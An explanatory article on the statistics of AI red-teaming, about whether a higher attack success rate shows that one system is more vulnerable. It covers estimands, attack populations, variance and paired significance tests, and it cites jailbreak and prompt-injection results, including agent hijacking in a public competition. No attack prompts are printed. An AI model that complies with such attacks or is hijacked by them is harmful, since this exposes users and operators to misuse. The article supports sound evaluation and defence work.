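# Does a higher attack success rate show that one AI system is more vulnerable than another?

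## What is being claimed when one system is called more vulnerable?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a plan or system to learn where it fails. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to test the security of classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In AI, the term now means structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually under controlled conditions and with the developer's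 cooperation.

Much of this testing produces a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR). People compare the ASRs of different AI systems and call the system with the higher rate more vulnerable. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what they mean by "vulnerable", which can mean at least three different things.

### How a test produces a rate

An attack goal is one harmful request that the attacker wants fulfilled, such as help with building a phishing website. The target system is the AI system under attack. It comprises more than the model: the standing instructions from its operator, the setting that governs how random its answers are, the limit on their length and any filters around it all belong to it, and a change in any of them can change the result. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success. It may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model. The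 rate is then a fraction:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{attack goals that the judge counts as met}}{\text{attack goals tried}}$$

If a team tries 100 goals and the judge counts 40 as met, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.40. The word "attack" is a little misleading because the rate is usually based on the number of goals, not tries, and an attacker may try one goal several times or in several wordings.

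The formula doesn't specify how to judge whether an attack succeeded. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 120 papers, found that studies differ mainly in how they make this judgment. Some check whether the response contains a stock refusal phrase, such as an apology. Others ask a language model to judge the response. The same set of responses can therefore yield two different ASRs.

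Researchers first needed the attack success rate (ASR) to show that new automated attacks beat older ones, and each group built its own test. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in the earlier literature, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the methods. It also showed that the number of tokens (word fragments) a system was allowed to generate, which earlier papers had not standardised, could change the ASR by up to 30%. The paper introduced a common set of 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed procedure, and used them to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Results like these can be used to rank systems as well as attacks.

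Buyers and governments want systems ranked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index that includes an adversarial test, and its stated aim is to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The security company Gray Swan publishes results for dozens of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where some benchmarks give the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. iAfrica's article on the tracker, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, also covers prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the AI system processes. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%, and the article calls the Nvidia model "most vulnerable".

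A gap that wide may well survive every objection. Still, "most vulnerable" is an inference from "94.3% in this test", and official evaluators sometimes make such inferences more cautiously. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against certain attacks than other Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The words "appears" and "potentially" qualify a conclusion that goes beyond the count of successful attacks.

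### Three claims in one sentence

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, distinguishes these claims. In its example, a research team tests a new attack method and an older one on a single system and obtains ASRs of 0.65 and 0.40. The same reasoning applies to two hypothetical systems under the same attack, system A with an ASR of 0.65 and system B with an ASR of 0.40.

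The descriptive claim is that A's attack success rate of 0.65 is higher than the other system's 0.40. It covers only the goals, settings, responses and judge's verdicts in this test, so only a counting error could make it false. The inferential claim is that A would also have the higher rate in a wider population of attacks, most of which nobody has run. The evaluative claim is that this difference makes A more vulnerable, which also assumes that the rate measures what the speaker cares about.

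Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with a clinical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or to standard care. Three years later, 65% of the patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on standard care. These percentages are certain for the patients in the trial, but a doctor reading the results wants to know about other patients, and the percentages are only evidence about them.

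Statisticians distinguish between an estimate and an estimand. The estimate is the number computed from the data, here 0.65 or 0.40. The estimand is the population quantity it stands for, here the three-year survival rate that all patients of the relevant kind would have under one treatment or the other. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug regulation, requires researchers to define the estimand before they design the trial. It shows why with a common case, in which some patients take an additional medicine during the trial. Researchers can ask how patients fare under the assigned treatment whatever else they take, or how they would have fared if the additional medicine had not been available. Both questions are sensible, but they have different answers, and researchers can't decide which to ask by analyzing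 the data.

For a red-team test in which each goal gets one try, Chouldechova and colleagues write the estimand, which they call the attack success probability, as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(L(P);P) = 1\,]$$

Here *P* is a harmful request drawn from a population 𝒟 of such requests, *L(P)* is the target system's response, and *s* is a perfect ruling on whether that response is the kind of failure at issue. Nobody observes the whole population or has access to the perfect ruling, so the test uses a finite list of requests and a fallible judge to produce an ASR. When we compare two systems, we are comparing their values of α, using their ASRs as evidence.

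### What a significance test adds

The most familiar reason an estimate differs from its estimand is sampling variation. If the team had drawn another hundred goals of the same kind, the count would have been somewhat different. It might have differed even with the same hundred goals, since many AI systems give varying answers to the same prompt. So when two systems have the same attack success probability, one will still usually have a higher ASR than the other.

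A hypothesis test is a way of deciding whether a gap is too large to attribute to chance. The analyst assumes that the two population quantities are equal and works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If that would happen rarely, conventionally less than 5% of the time, the analyst rejects the assumption and calls the difference statistically significant. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a comparison of AI agents in attack and defence, describes this convention as accepting a 5% chance of concluding that the two success rates differ when they might actually be equal. The 5% is the rate of false alarms when there is no difference to find. It does not mean that a particular significant result has a 95% chance of being true. A gap that falls short of significance also does not show that the systems are equal, because the test may have been too small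 to detect a difference.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. The procedure for computing it would produce a range containing the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, the model produced a response that the judge rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur, who works for a security vendor, notes that the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts had failed. The interval is sound for the rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would want to know. Nobody can calculate that rate from the published figures.

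Tests and intervals account only for sampling variation, so they cannot fix a comparison between mismatched quantities. Suppose the researchers in the clinical trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. Everyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so the comparison favors whichever treatment is measured over the shorter period, and a useless treatment could appear better. Enrolling more patients would not help. With a large enough trial, the difference would become significant because the two survival rates really do differ, but it would not show which treatment is better. Chouldechova and colleagues remark that no reasonable medical study would do this, but that red-team studies commonly do something like it, for instance by comparing an ASR that allows one try per goal with one that allows hundreds.

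Even a fair comparison of three-year survival would not settle whether one treatment is "superior" to another. The treatment under which more patients live may have terrible side effects, or cost more than most of them can pay. Comparisons of attack success rates have the same gap. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately silly definition under which an attack succeeds whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus". One could measure that rate very precisely, but a system that scored higher on it would be no less safe. Real definitions are better, but they also need a reason for treating a higher rate as greater vulnerability, and statistical precision does not provide one.

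### What a bare count can establish

Descriptive claims are still enough for some purposes, most plainly for proving that a failure exists. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. This shows that none of the 13 is immune, and we can conclude that without defining a population or calculating an interval, even if the participants were wholly unrepresentative.

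Kaur quantifies the strength of such a proof. If a testing procedure produces a false alarm one time in a hundred, a failure that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the system is capable of that output by a hundred. Finding no failures barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, however many prompts the testers used. A single failure proves that the system can fail, but it can also be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. Suppose testers run 520 prompts to compare a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. They should expect about five failures at 1%, so if they see only one, Kaur's figures favour the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven.

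A second use is the regression check, which in software testing means confirming that an old fault has not come back. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to track the problems they find and to verify that the repairs do not create new ones. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI found that a publicly known attack on an earlier DeepSeek model worked without modification on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One success is enough to show that the vulnerability remains. A single refusal would have shown less, because the attack might have worked on the next try.

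A count also depends on what testers have tried. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), existing practice suggests that the main aim of AI red teaming is coverage, a view of the whole range of harms a system might produce. Testers with that aim do well to look wherever they suspect trouble and move on once they find it, but attempts chosen this way make a poor sample.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof" or finds unforeseen kinds of failure, because such work does not set out to measure anything. Their criticism applies to ASRs that are used in comparisons, and their position on these has softened somewhat. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), concluded that ASRs generally should not be compared across time,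 settings or systems. The later paper allows comparison if the two estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the ASRs measure them accurately (measurement validity). The later position seems better, since a flat prohibition would also rule out comparisons between systems that were tested with the same attacks under the same conditions and scored by a judge of known accuracy.

In practice those two requirements break up into a longer chain, of which statistical methods can secure only some links. Someone who infers from a higher ASR that one system is more vulnerable than another is committed to all of the following:

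1. There is a definite population of attacks that the claim is about, and both ASRs are estimates for it.
2. The gap is larger than sampling variation would readily produce between two equally vulnerable systems.
3. The test was large enough to detect a difference of the size that matters.
4. The analysis allows for attacks that resemble one another. Fifty rewordings of one request tell us less than fifty separate requests.
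5. If the attackers searched for attacks that work, and did not draw them from the population, the analysis takes account of the search and of the system on which they ran it.
6. The judge's errors do not favour either system.
7. The attack success probability, with the number of tries that the test allowed, is a fair measure of what "vulnerable" means to the person who has to act on the result.

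## Which population of attacks is the claim about?

Suppose two AI systems each respond the same way every time they get the same prompt. A red team tries 100 attack prompts on each, and 50 succeed against system A and 52 against system B. B has the higher ASR on these prompts, and a rerun would give the same counts. It is much less clear that B would also have the higher rate on another 100 prompts of the same kind. If half of all such prompts succeed, the number of successes in a random 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so it typically lands about 5 away from 50, and a gap of 2 is unremarkable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives this example for two models' correct answers to true-or-false questions, and the arithmetic is the same for attacks.

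People who compare ASRs may have at least three populations of attacks in mind. The narrowest is the set of prompts in the test, so the only randomness is in the system's responses. The success probability averaged over these prompts is the fixed-set rate. A wider population is all the prompts that the test set represents, most of which nobody has written, and the average over it is the general rate. The third population is the attacks that the system will face in deployment, which can differ from the test prompts in topic, skill and frequency. A buyer may care more about these attacks than about the other two populations.

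### Writing down the target

In cybersecurity, a threat model describes where an attacker can get in and what would count as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea to red teaming with a "probabilistic threat model" that has three parts, (*s*, 𝒟, 𝒞). The success criterion *s* is the perfect ruling on a response, and the goal distribution 𝒟 is the population of requests, including how much weight each has. Both appear in the formula for the attack success probability. The conditions 𝒞 cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target system itself or has to transfer them from another system. Chouldechova and colleagues note that probabilistic definitions have been central to other research on machine learning security but remain largely absent from red teaming.

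A bank that is choosing a chatbot might fill in the three parts as follows. The goals are the requests for help with fraud that its customers send in a typical month, weighted by frequency. A response is a failure if the bank's compliance staff would rule that it breaks bank policy. The attacker sends one message through the ordinary chat window and knows nothing about the operator's instructions. Another bank might want different entries, but it could see at once whether the first bank's test applies to its own case.

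The three populations are then three choices of 𝒟. If *p*(*P*) is the probability that prompt *P* succeeds on a single try against a given system, the attack success probability is

$$\alpha(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,p(P)\,]$$

For the fixed-set rate, 𝒟 is uniform over the *n* test prompts, so α is the average of their success probabilities. For the general rate, 𝒟 is the wider population of attacks, and for deployment it is the stream of attacks the system receives.

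The weights matter because success probabilities differ so much between prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts from two public collections to four small open-weight models. Each model refused at least 78.5% of the time overall, but the compliance rate was 45.9% on the 112 prompts that a keyword search linked to copyright. A set with a larger share of copyright prompts would have produced a higher ASR for the same models.

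### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency to which CAISI belongs, made the same distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. If we count successful attacks instead of correct answers, benchmark accuracy becomes the fixed-set rate and generalized accuracy becomes the general rate.

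Keller and colleagues used simulated data and the results of 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the 95% confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the questions having been drawn from a larger population. As a result, the same answers may show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

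The summary also describes a common mismatch between method and target. Many evaluators calculate the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from its target, by dividing the standard deviation of the scores on the *n* questions by √*n*. This is valid for generalized accuracy, but it produces intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which describes only the fixed set of questions. NIST also recommends mixed models, a type of regression that can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

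NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to use, but asks them to base the choice on their purpose and to state it. The same logic applies to red teaming, but none of NIST's three benchmarks contains attacks, so we can't assume that the two kinds of interval differ by the same amount in red teaming.

### Splitting the variance

It is easiest to see why the intervals are wider in the framework of *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide for people who test language models. Miller assumes that the questions in a test are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. For a red-team test, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that prompt *i* succeeds on one try. The team tries each of *n* prompts *K* times and averages all the results. The *K* tries of prompt *i* are repeated measurements of *p<sub>i</sub>*. Treating them as *K* chances for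 the attacker to meet a goal would change the estimand.

One try has the variance of a weighted coin toss, *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), and the average of *K* independent tries has that variance divided by *K*. But the prompt is itself a random draw, and another prompt would have had another success probability. By the law of total variance, we add the variance of the success probabilities to the average variance around them. Averaging over *n* independent prompts then divides the sum by *n*:

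$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{K}\right)$$

Var(*p*) is the variance between prompts, which Wang calls data noise. The other term contains the average variance within a prompt, or prediction noise. If the target is the fixed-set rate, the prompts are fixed, so only the within-prompt term remains, and it shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. If the target is the general rate, the variance of the estimate cannot fall below Var(*p*)/*n*, however many responses the team collects to the same prompts.

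Miller works through a case in which success probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of *p* is then 1/2 and the average of *p*² is 1/3, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

With one try per prompt, the sum is 1/4. With *K* tries, it is 1/4 × (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Two tries therefore cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third is variance between prompts.

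For a test of 100 prompts with these values, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

| Tries per prompt | Total responses | Margin for the fixed-set rate | Margin for the general rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±8.0 | ±9.8 |
| 2 | 200 | ±5.7 | ±8.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±6.2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±5.7 |

Increasing the tries per prompt from ten to a hundred takes 9,000 more responses and narrows the general margin by about half a point. If a team instead used its original 1,000 responses on 1,000 different prompts, with one try each, its general margin would be ±3.1 points. For the same number of responses, new prompts give a more precise estimate of the general rate than repeats do, although someone has to write them.

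It is a mistake to treat 1,000 responses to 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results because, as Miller warns, answers to the same question are not independent draws. Doing so gives a margin of ±3.1 percentage points, which is half the correct margin for the general rate and wider than the correct margin for the fixed-set rate. Wang finds a different error in Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents. Its published intervals reflect only the variation among repeated runs. Such intervals suit a claim about those tasks, but most readers want to know about the ability the tasks are meant to measure.

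A test with one try per prompt can't separate the variance between prompts from the variance between repeated tries at the same prompt. If half the prompts always succeed and half never do, the test gives the same kind of data as if every prompt succeeded half the time. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one on the validity of logical arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating the questions would therefore improve the general estimate less on the table task than on the logic task.

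### Do repeated attacks vary as much as in the uniform case?

Wang measured both kinds of noise in many comparisons between pairs of models. At temperatures (the randomness setting) of 0.7 to 1, prediction noise tended to be larger than data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. But all of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and refusals seem to behave differently.

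Larsen's models were fairly consistent. At a temperature of 1.0, with five tries per prompt, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Some of these label changes came from the judge's inconsistency, not the model's. In Miller's uniform case, two thirds of prompts would give mixed results over five tries, even with only two possible labels. Larsen's lower rates suggest that differences between harmful prompts make up a larger share of the variance than in the uniform case, and that repeated tries can remove less than two thirds of it. But Larsen used plain harmful requests without attack wording, and models with at most 12 billion parameters. Attacks that bring a larger system to the edge of refusing may produce less consistent results.

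Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make responses nearly deterministic, unless the tester wants to study the system at that temperature. In the uniform case, every prompt with a success probability above one half would always succeed, and every other prompt would always fail. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance, which repetition cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average success rate can also change. If success probabilities run uniformly from 1/3 to 1, their mean is 2/3, and at temperature zero it becomes 3/4.

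Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The one-try ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, even though the success probability fell for many prompts as the temperature rose, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. An estimate of the variance split therefore applies to the setting in which the team measured it, which is one more reason to state the conditions 𝒞.

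### Can hand-written prompts stand for a population?

Miller presents the super-population as a supposition, and for most tests that supposition is literally false. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that only 7.0% relied exclusively on random sampling. Another 12.3% used only convenience samples, which are readily accessible datasets, and 27.0% used them in part. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, only 16% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

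Social scientists have the same difficulty. Berk and Freedman (2001) write in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* that researchers on punishment and social control typically want to generalize from their data to some larger context. In the 2012 version, they call inference from convenience samples "a risky business" and argue that statistical technique is of limited use without a deep understanding of how the data arose.

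To create attack prompts, someone often reads a usage policy, thinks of requests that would violate it, removes duplicates and stops at a round number. The best defence of the super-population is that this person could easily have written other prompts, so we can define a narrow but real population as the prompts that similar writers would produce from the same instructions. A team could test the assumption by having several people write prompt sets independently and checking whether their ASRs vary more than the formula predicts.

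Without such a check, the interval may be too wide or too narrow. A writer who spreads prompts evenly over many topics may get a more balanced set than a random draw would, so the formula overstates the uncertainty. If the writer produces many variations on a few ideas, the prompts are not independent and the formula understates the uncertainty. If the writer kept only prompts that had already worked on some system, the set is the result of a search, not a sample.

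It still seems reasonable to assume, hypothetically, that the prompts were a random sample. If the gap between two systems could easily be due to chance even then, a general claim has little support. If the gap is too large for that, it supports the claim for prompts much like those in the test, but extending the claim further requires an argument about the prompts themselves.

That argument can fail badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another research team had written, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. Even before any attack was applied, some systems had high ASRs on these prompts, reaching 0.8 to 0.94 in certain categories. One "harmful" prompt was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate the provider's policy for one, arguably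 for seven and clearly not for two. Adding a thousand more prompts of this kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate for the wrong population.

Writers may also misjudge how difficult their items are. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. If the same is true of attack prompts, a set that its author considers a fair mixture of easy and hard attacks may not be one for the systems under test.

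It is also unclear how broadly to define "similar prompts". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats whole safety benchmarks as samples, along with scaffolds, the software around a model that organises its work. Using five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, it estimates how well the models' relative positions would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate is a coefficient between 0 and 1, where a high value means that differences between models are likely to persist. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Models that did relatively well on one benchmark often did relatively badly on another, and this interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variance. With only five models and such a wide interval, the result doesn't show that safety rankings fail to generalize. But it does mean that a difference on one benchmark, even a precisely measured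 one, is weak evidence of a difference in overall safety.

### Attacks in deployment

A company that can draw a random sample from the harmful requests in its own logs doesn't need a hypothetical super-population. Chouldechova and colleagues give this as a case in which rates for two types of harm, such as adult content and crime, are clearly worth comparing. The difference would show how much more often the system misbehaves in one area than in the other under typical use. It would not show that the system is more vulnerable to one type in some absolute sense, since requests of that type might simply be harder to refuse. When the prompts instead come from a developer's "rather arbitrary heuristics", the comparison doesn't support even the conclusion about typical use, because the prompts chosen for one category may happen to be much harder to refuse than those chosen for the other.

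Two systems may attract different users, so if each company measures the ASR on its own traffic, the gap reflects the attackers as well as the systems. Testing both systems on the same sample removes that difference, but the result applies only to the traffic and period the sample came from, and attackers may change their methods once a system is in use. A confidence interval for the general rate does not account for differences in traffic or changes in attackers' methods.

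### When the fixed-set rate is enough

Wang accepts a fixed-set analysis only where the particular questions are the goal, as in a driving theory test with published questions or an attempt to solve important open problems. Such cases are more common in red teaming than in ordinary testing. An operator may want to know whether a repair blocks the 40 attacks that customers have reported. A contract may list prompts that a system must refuse. Some attack templates circulate publicly and people copy them word for word, so a buyer might reasonably ask which of two systems resists those templates better. In these cases, the prompts are the whole population of interest, so the variance between them is irrelevant.

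Responses to the same prompt still vary from one try to the next, and for this purpose the tester needs repeated tries. Larsen compared the label from a single response with the most frequent label over many responses from Llama 3.1 8B. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0, where three tries raised the agreement to about 95%. At 90.3% agreement, the operator with 40 reported attacks would get about four wrong verdicts from trying each attack once. Even the most frequent label is a lenient standard for a repair, because a prompt that the system refuses nine times out of ten will still work for anyone who keeps trying.

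## How is a difference between two attack success rates tested?

In an invented test, a team tries the same 200 attack prompts once each on two systems, A and B. The attacks succeed 60 times against A and 44 times against B, so the ASRs are 30% and 22%. The team also knows what happened on each prompt:

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds against A** | 34 | 26 | 60 |
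| **Fails against A** | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| **Total** | 44 | 156 | 200 |

A's attack success rate is 8 percentage points higher in these 400 responses, and the team wants to know whether A's general rate is also higher. The calculations below assume that the prompts are independent random draws from the population they represent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Real red-team data often violate both assumptions, but the methods are easier to follow when they hold.

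### Treating the two ASRs as separate results

The simplest analysis uses only the totals. With one try per prompt, the standard error of an ASR is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ASR}\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}}$$

which is 3.24 points for A and 2.93 points for B. If the two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. We add them even though we are subtracting the rates, because a chance error in either rate changes the gap:

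$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{3.24^2 + 2.93^2} \approx 4.37 \text{ points}$$

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *z* = 8/4.37 ≈ 1.83. If the general rates were equal, *z* would approximately follow the standard normal distribution and would be at least 1.83 away from zero about 6.7% of the time. That percentage is the *p*-value, and it is above the conventional 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.37, or from −0.6 to 16.6 points, where a negative value means B has the higher rate.

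Many textbooks use a slightly different standard error for the test. If the two rates are equal, the best estimate of their common value is the combined rate, 104 successes in 400 tries, or 26%. Using this rate for both systems gives *z* = 1.82 and almost the same *p*-value.

The calculation is two-sided, meaning that it counts large gaps in either direction. A team that only wanted to know whether A was worse could count gaps in that direction alone, which would halve the *p*-value to about 0.034 and make the result significant. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, accept one-sided tests for one-sided questions. But the team has to choose the direction before it sees the results. If it would also have reported that B was worse, it should use the two-sided *p*-value.

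### Comparing the systems prompt by prompt

The unpaired analysis ignores that both systems faced the same 200 prompts. The two systems had the same outcome on 164 of them. The whole gap comes from the other 36, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Of these prompts, 26 succeeded only against A and 10 only against B, so the gap is (26 − 10)/200, or 8 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. A's general rate is the probability that a prompt succeeds against both systems plus the probability that it succeeds against A alone. B's is the same first probability plus the probability that it succeeds against B alone. If the general rates are equal, the two "alone" probabilities must be equal too, so each discordant prompt is like the toss of a fair coin. In 36 tosses we expect 18 heads, with a standard deviation of 3. The 26 prompts that succeeded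 only against A are 8 more than expected, so

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{26-10}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 2.67$$

where *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts. The normal distribution then gives a *p*-value of about 0.008. We can also calculate it exactly, by adding up the probabilities of 10 or fewer heads in 36 tosses and doubling the sum to cover both directions:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{36}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{36} \approx 0.011$$

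Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found, in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, that the exact version is needlessly cautious. They calculated how often several versions of the test would raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with equal rates and between 10 and 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so it also misses real differences more often than it has to. The *z* version averaged 4.3% but went slightly over 5% in 29% of the scenarios. They recommend a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact two-sided *p*-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and for the 26 and 10 prompts the test gives a *p*-value of 0.008.

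They also advise against a "continuity-corrected" version of the *z* test, which is about as cautious as the exact test. *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models (Chandrahas, 2026), uses the exact version of McNemar's test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected version above, so its users always get a version that Fagerland and colleagues advise against. In the invented example, the corrected version gives 0.012, which leaves the verdict unchanged.

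McNemar's test doesn't provide an interval. For that, we score each prompt by the difference between its two outcomes: 1 if it succeeded only against A, −1 if only against B, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores *d<sub>i</sub>* is the gap of 0.08, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d\,)^2} \approx 2.95 \text{ points}$$

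The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.95, or 2.2 to 13.8 points, which excludes zero. This formula also works when the team tries each prompt several times and uses the share of successful tries as the outcome. McNemar's test can't be used in that case because it requires a yes-or-no outcome for each prompt.

### Why pairing helps

Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, whichever system receives them. If the 200 prompts happen to include many such prompts, both ASRs will be too high, but much of this error disappears when we subtract one from the other. The unpaired formula treats the two errors as unrelated and so overstates the uncertainty. Miller gives the correction, which for attack success probabilities *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* on the same prompt is

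$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive if prompts that tend to succeed against one system also tend to succeed against the other. Randomness in the systems' responses doesn't contribute to the covariance, because the randomness in A's response to a prompt is independent of the randomness in B's.

We can estimate the covariance from the table. If the outcomes were unrelated, we would expect 0.30 × 0.22 = 6.6% of prompts, or about 13, to succeed against both systems. Instead, 34 did, or 17%, so the estimated covariance is 0.17 − 0.066 = 0.104. Before dividing by *n*, the unpaired variance is 0.21 + 0.1716 = 0.3816. Subtracting twice the covariance, 2 × 0.104, leaves 0.1736, less than half as much. Without pairing, the team would need about 440 prompts on each system to get the same precision.

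When both systems' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.) The correlation in the invented test is about 0.55. Miller expects question scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models and calls the gain in precision "free". This expectation seems reasonable for plain harmful requests but could fail for specialised attacks. If A was vulnerable mostly to role-play and B mostly to requests in rare languages, the covariance could be negative. The paired interval would then be wider than the unpaired one, but it would still be the correct one.

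### When only the totals are available

Developers often publish a system's ASR but not the result for each prompt, and two reports may have used different random subsets of a prompt collection. In either case, only the unpaired test is available, and Miller notes that it works for both. Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests to compare nine models' accuracy on a public benchmark because only their overall scores were available.

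If both systems faced the same prompts, the missing information can matter a great deal. ASRs of 30% and 22% on 200 prompts are compatible with anything from 0 to 44 prompts that succeed against both systems:

| Succeed against both | Only against A | Only against B | McNemar's *z* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 44 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 47 | 31 | 1.81 | 0.07 |
| 34 | 26 | 10 | 2.67 | 0.008 |
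| 44 | 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.00006 |

The row with 13 shared successes, roughly the number we would expect if the outcomes were unrelated, has about the same *p*-value as the unpaired test. When the overlap is greater than that, the unpaired test is conservative, so it may miss a difference that the full data would show.

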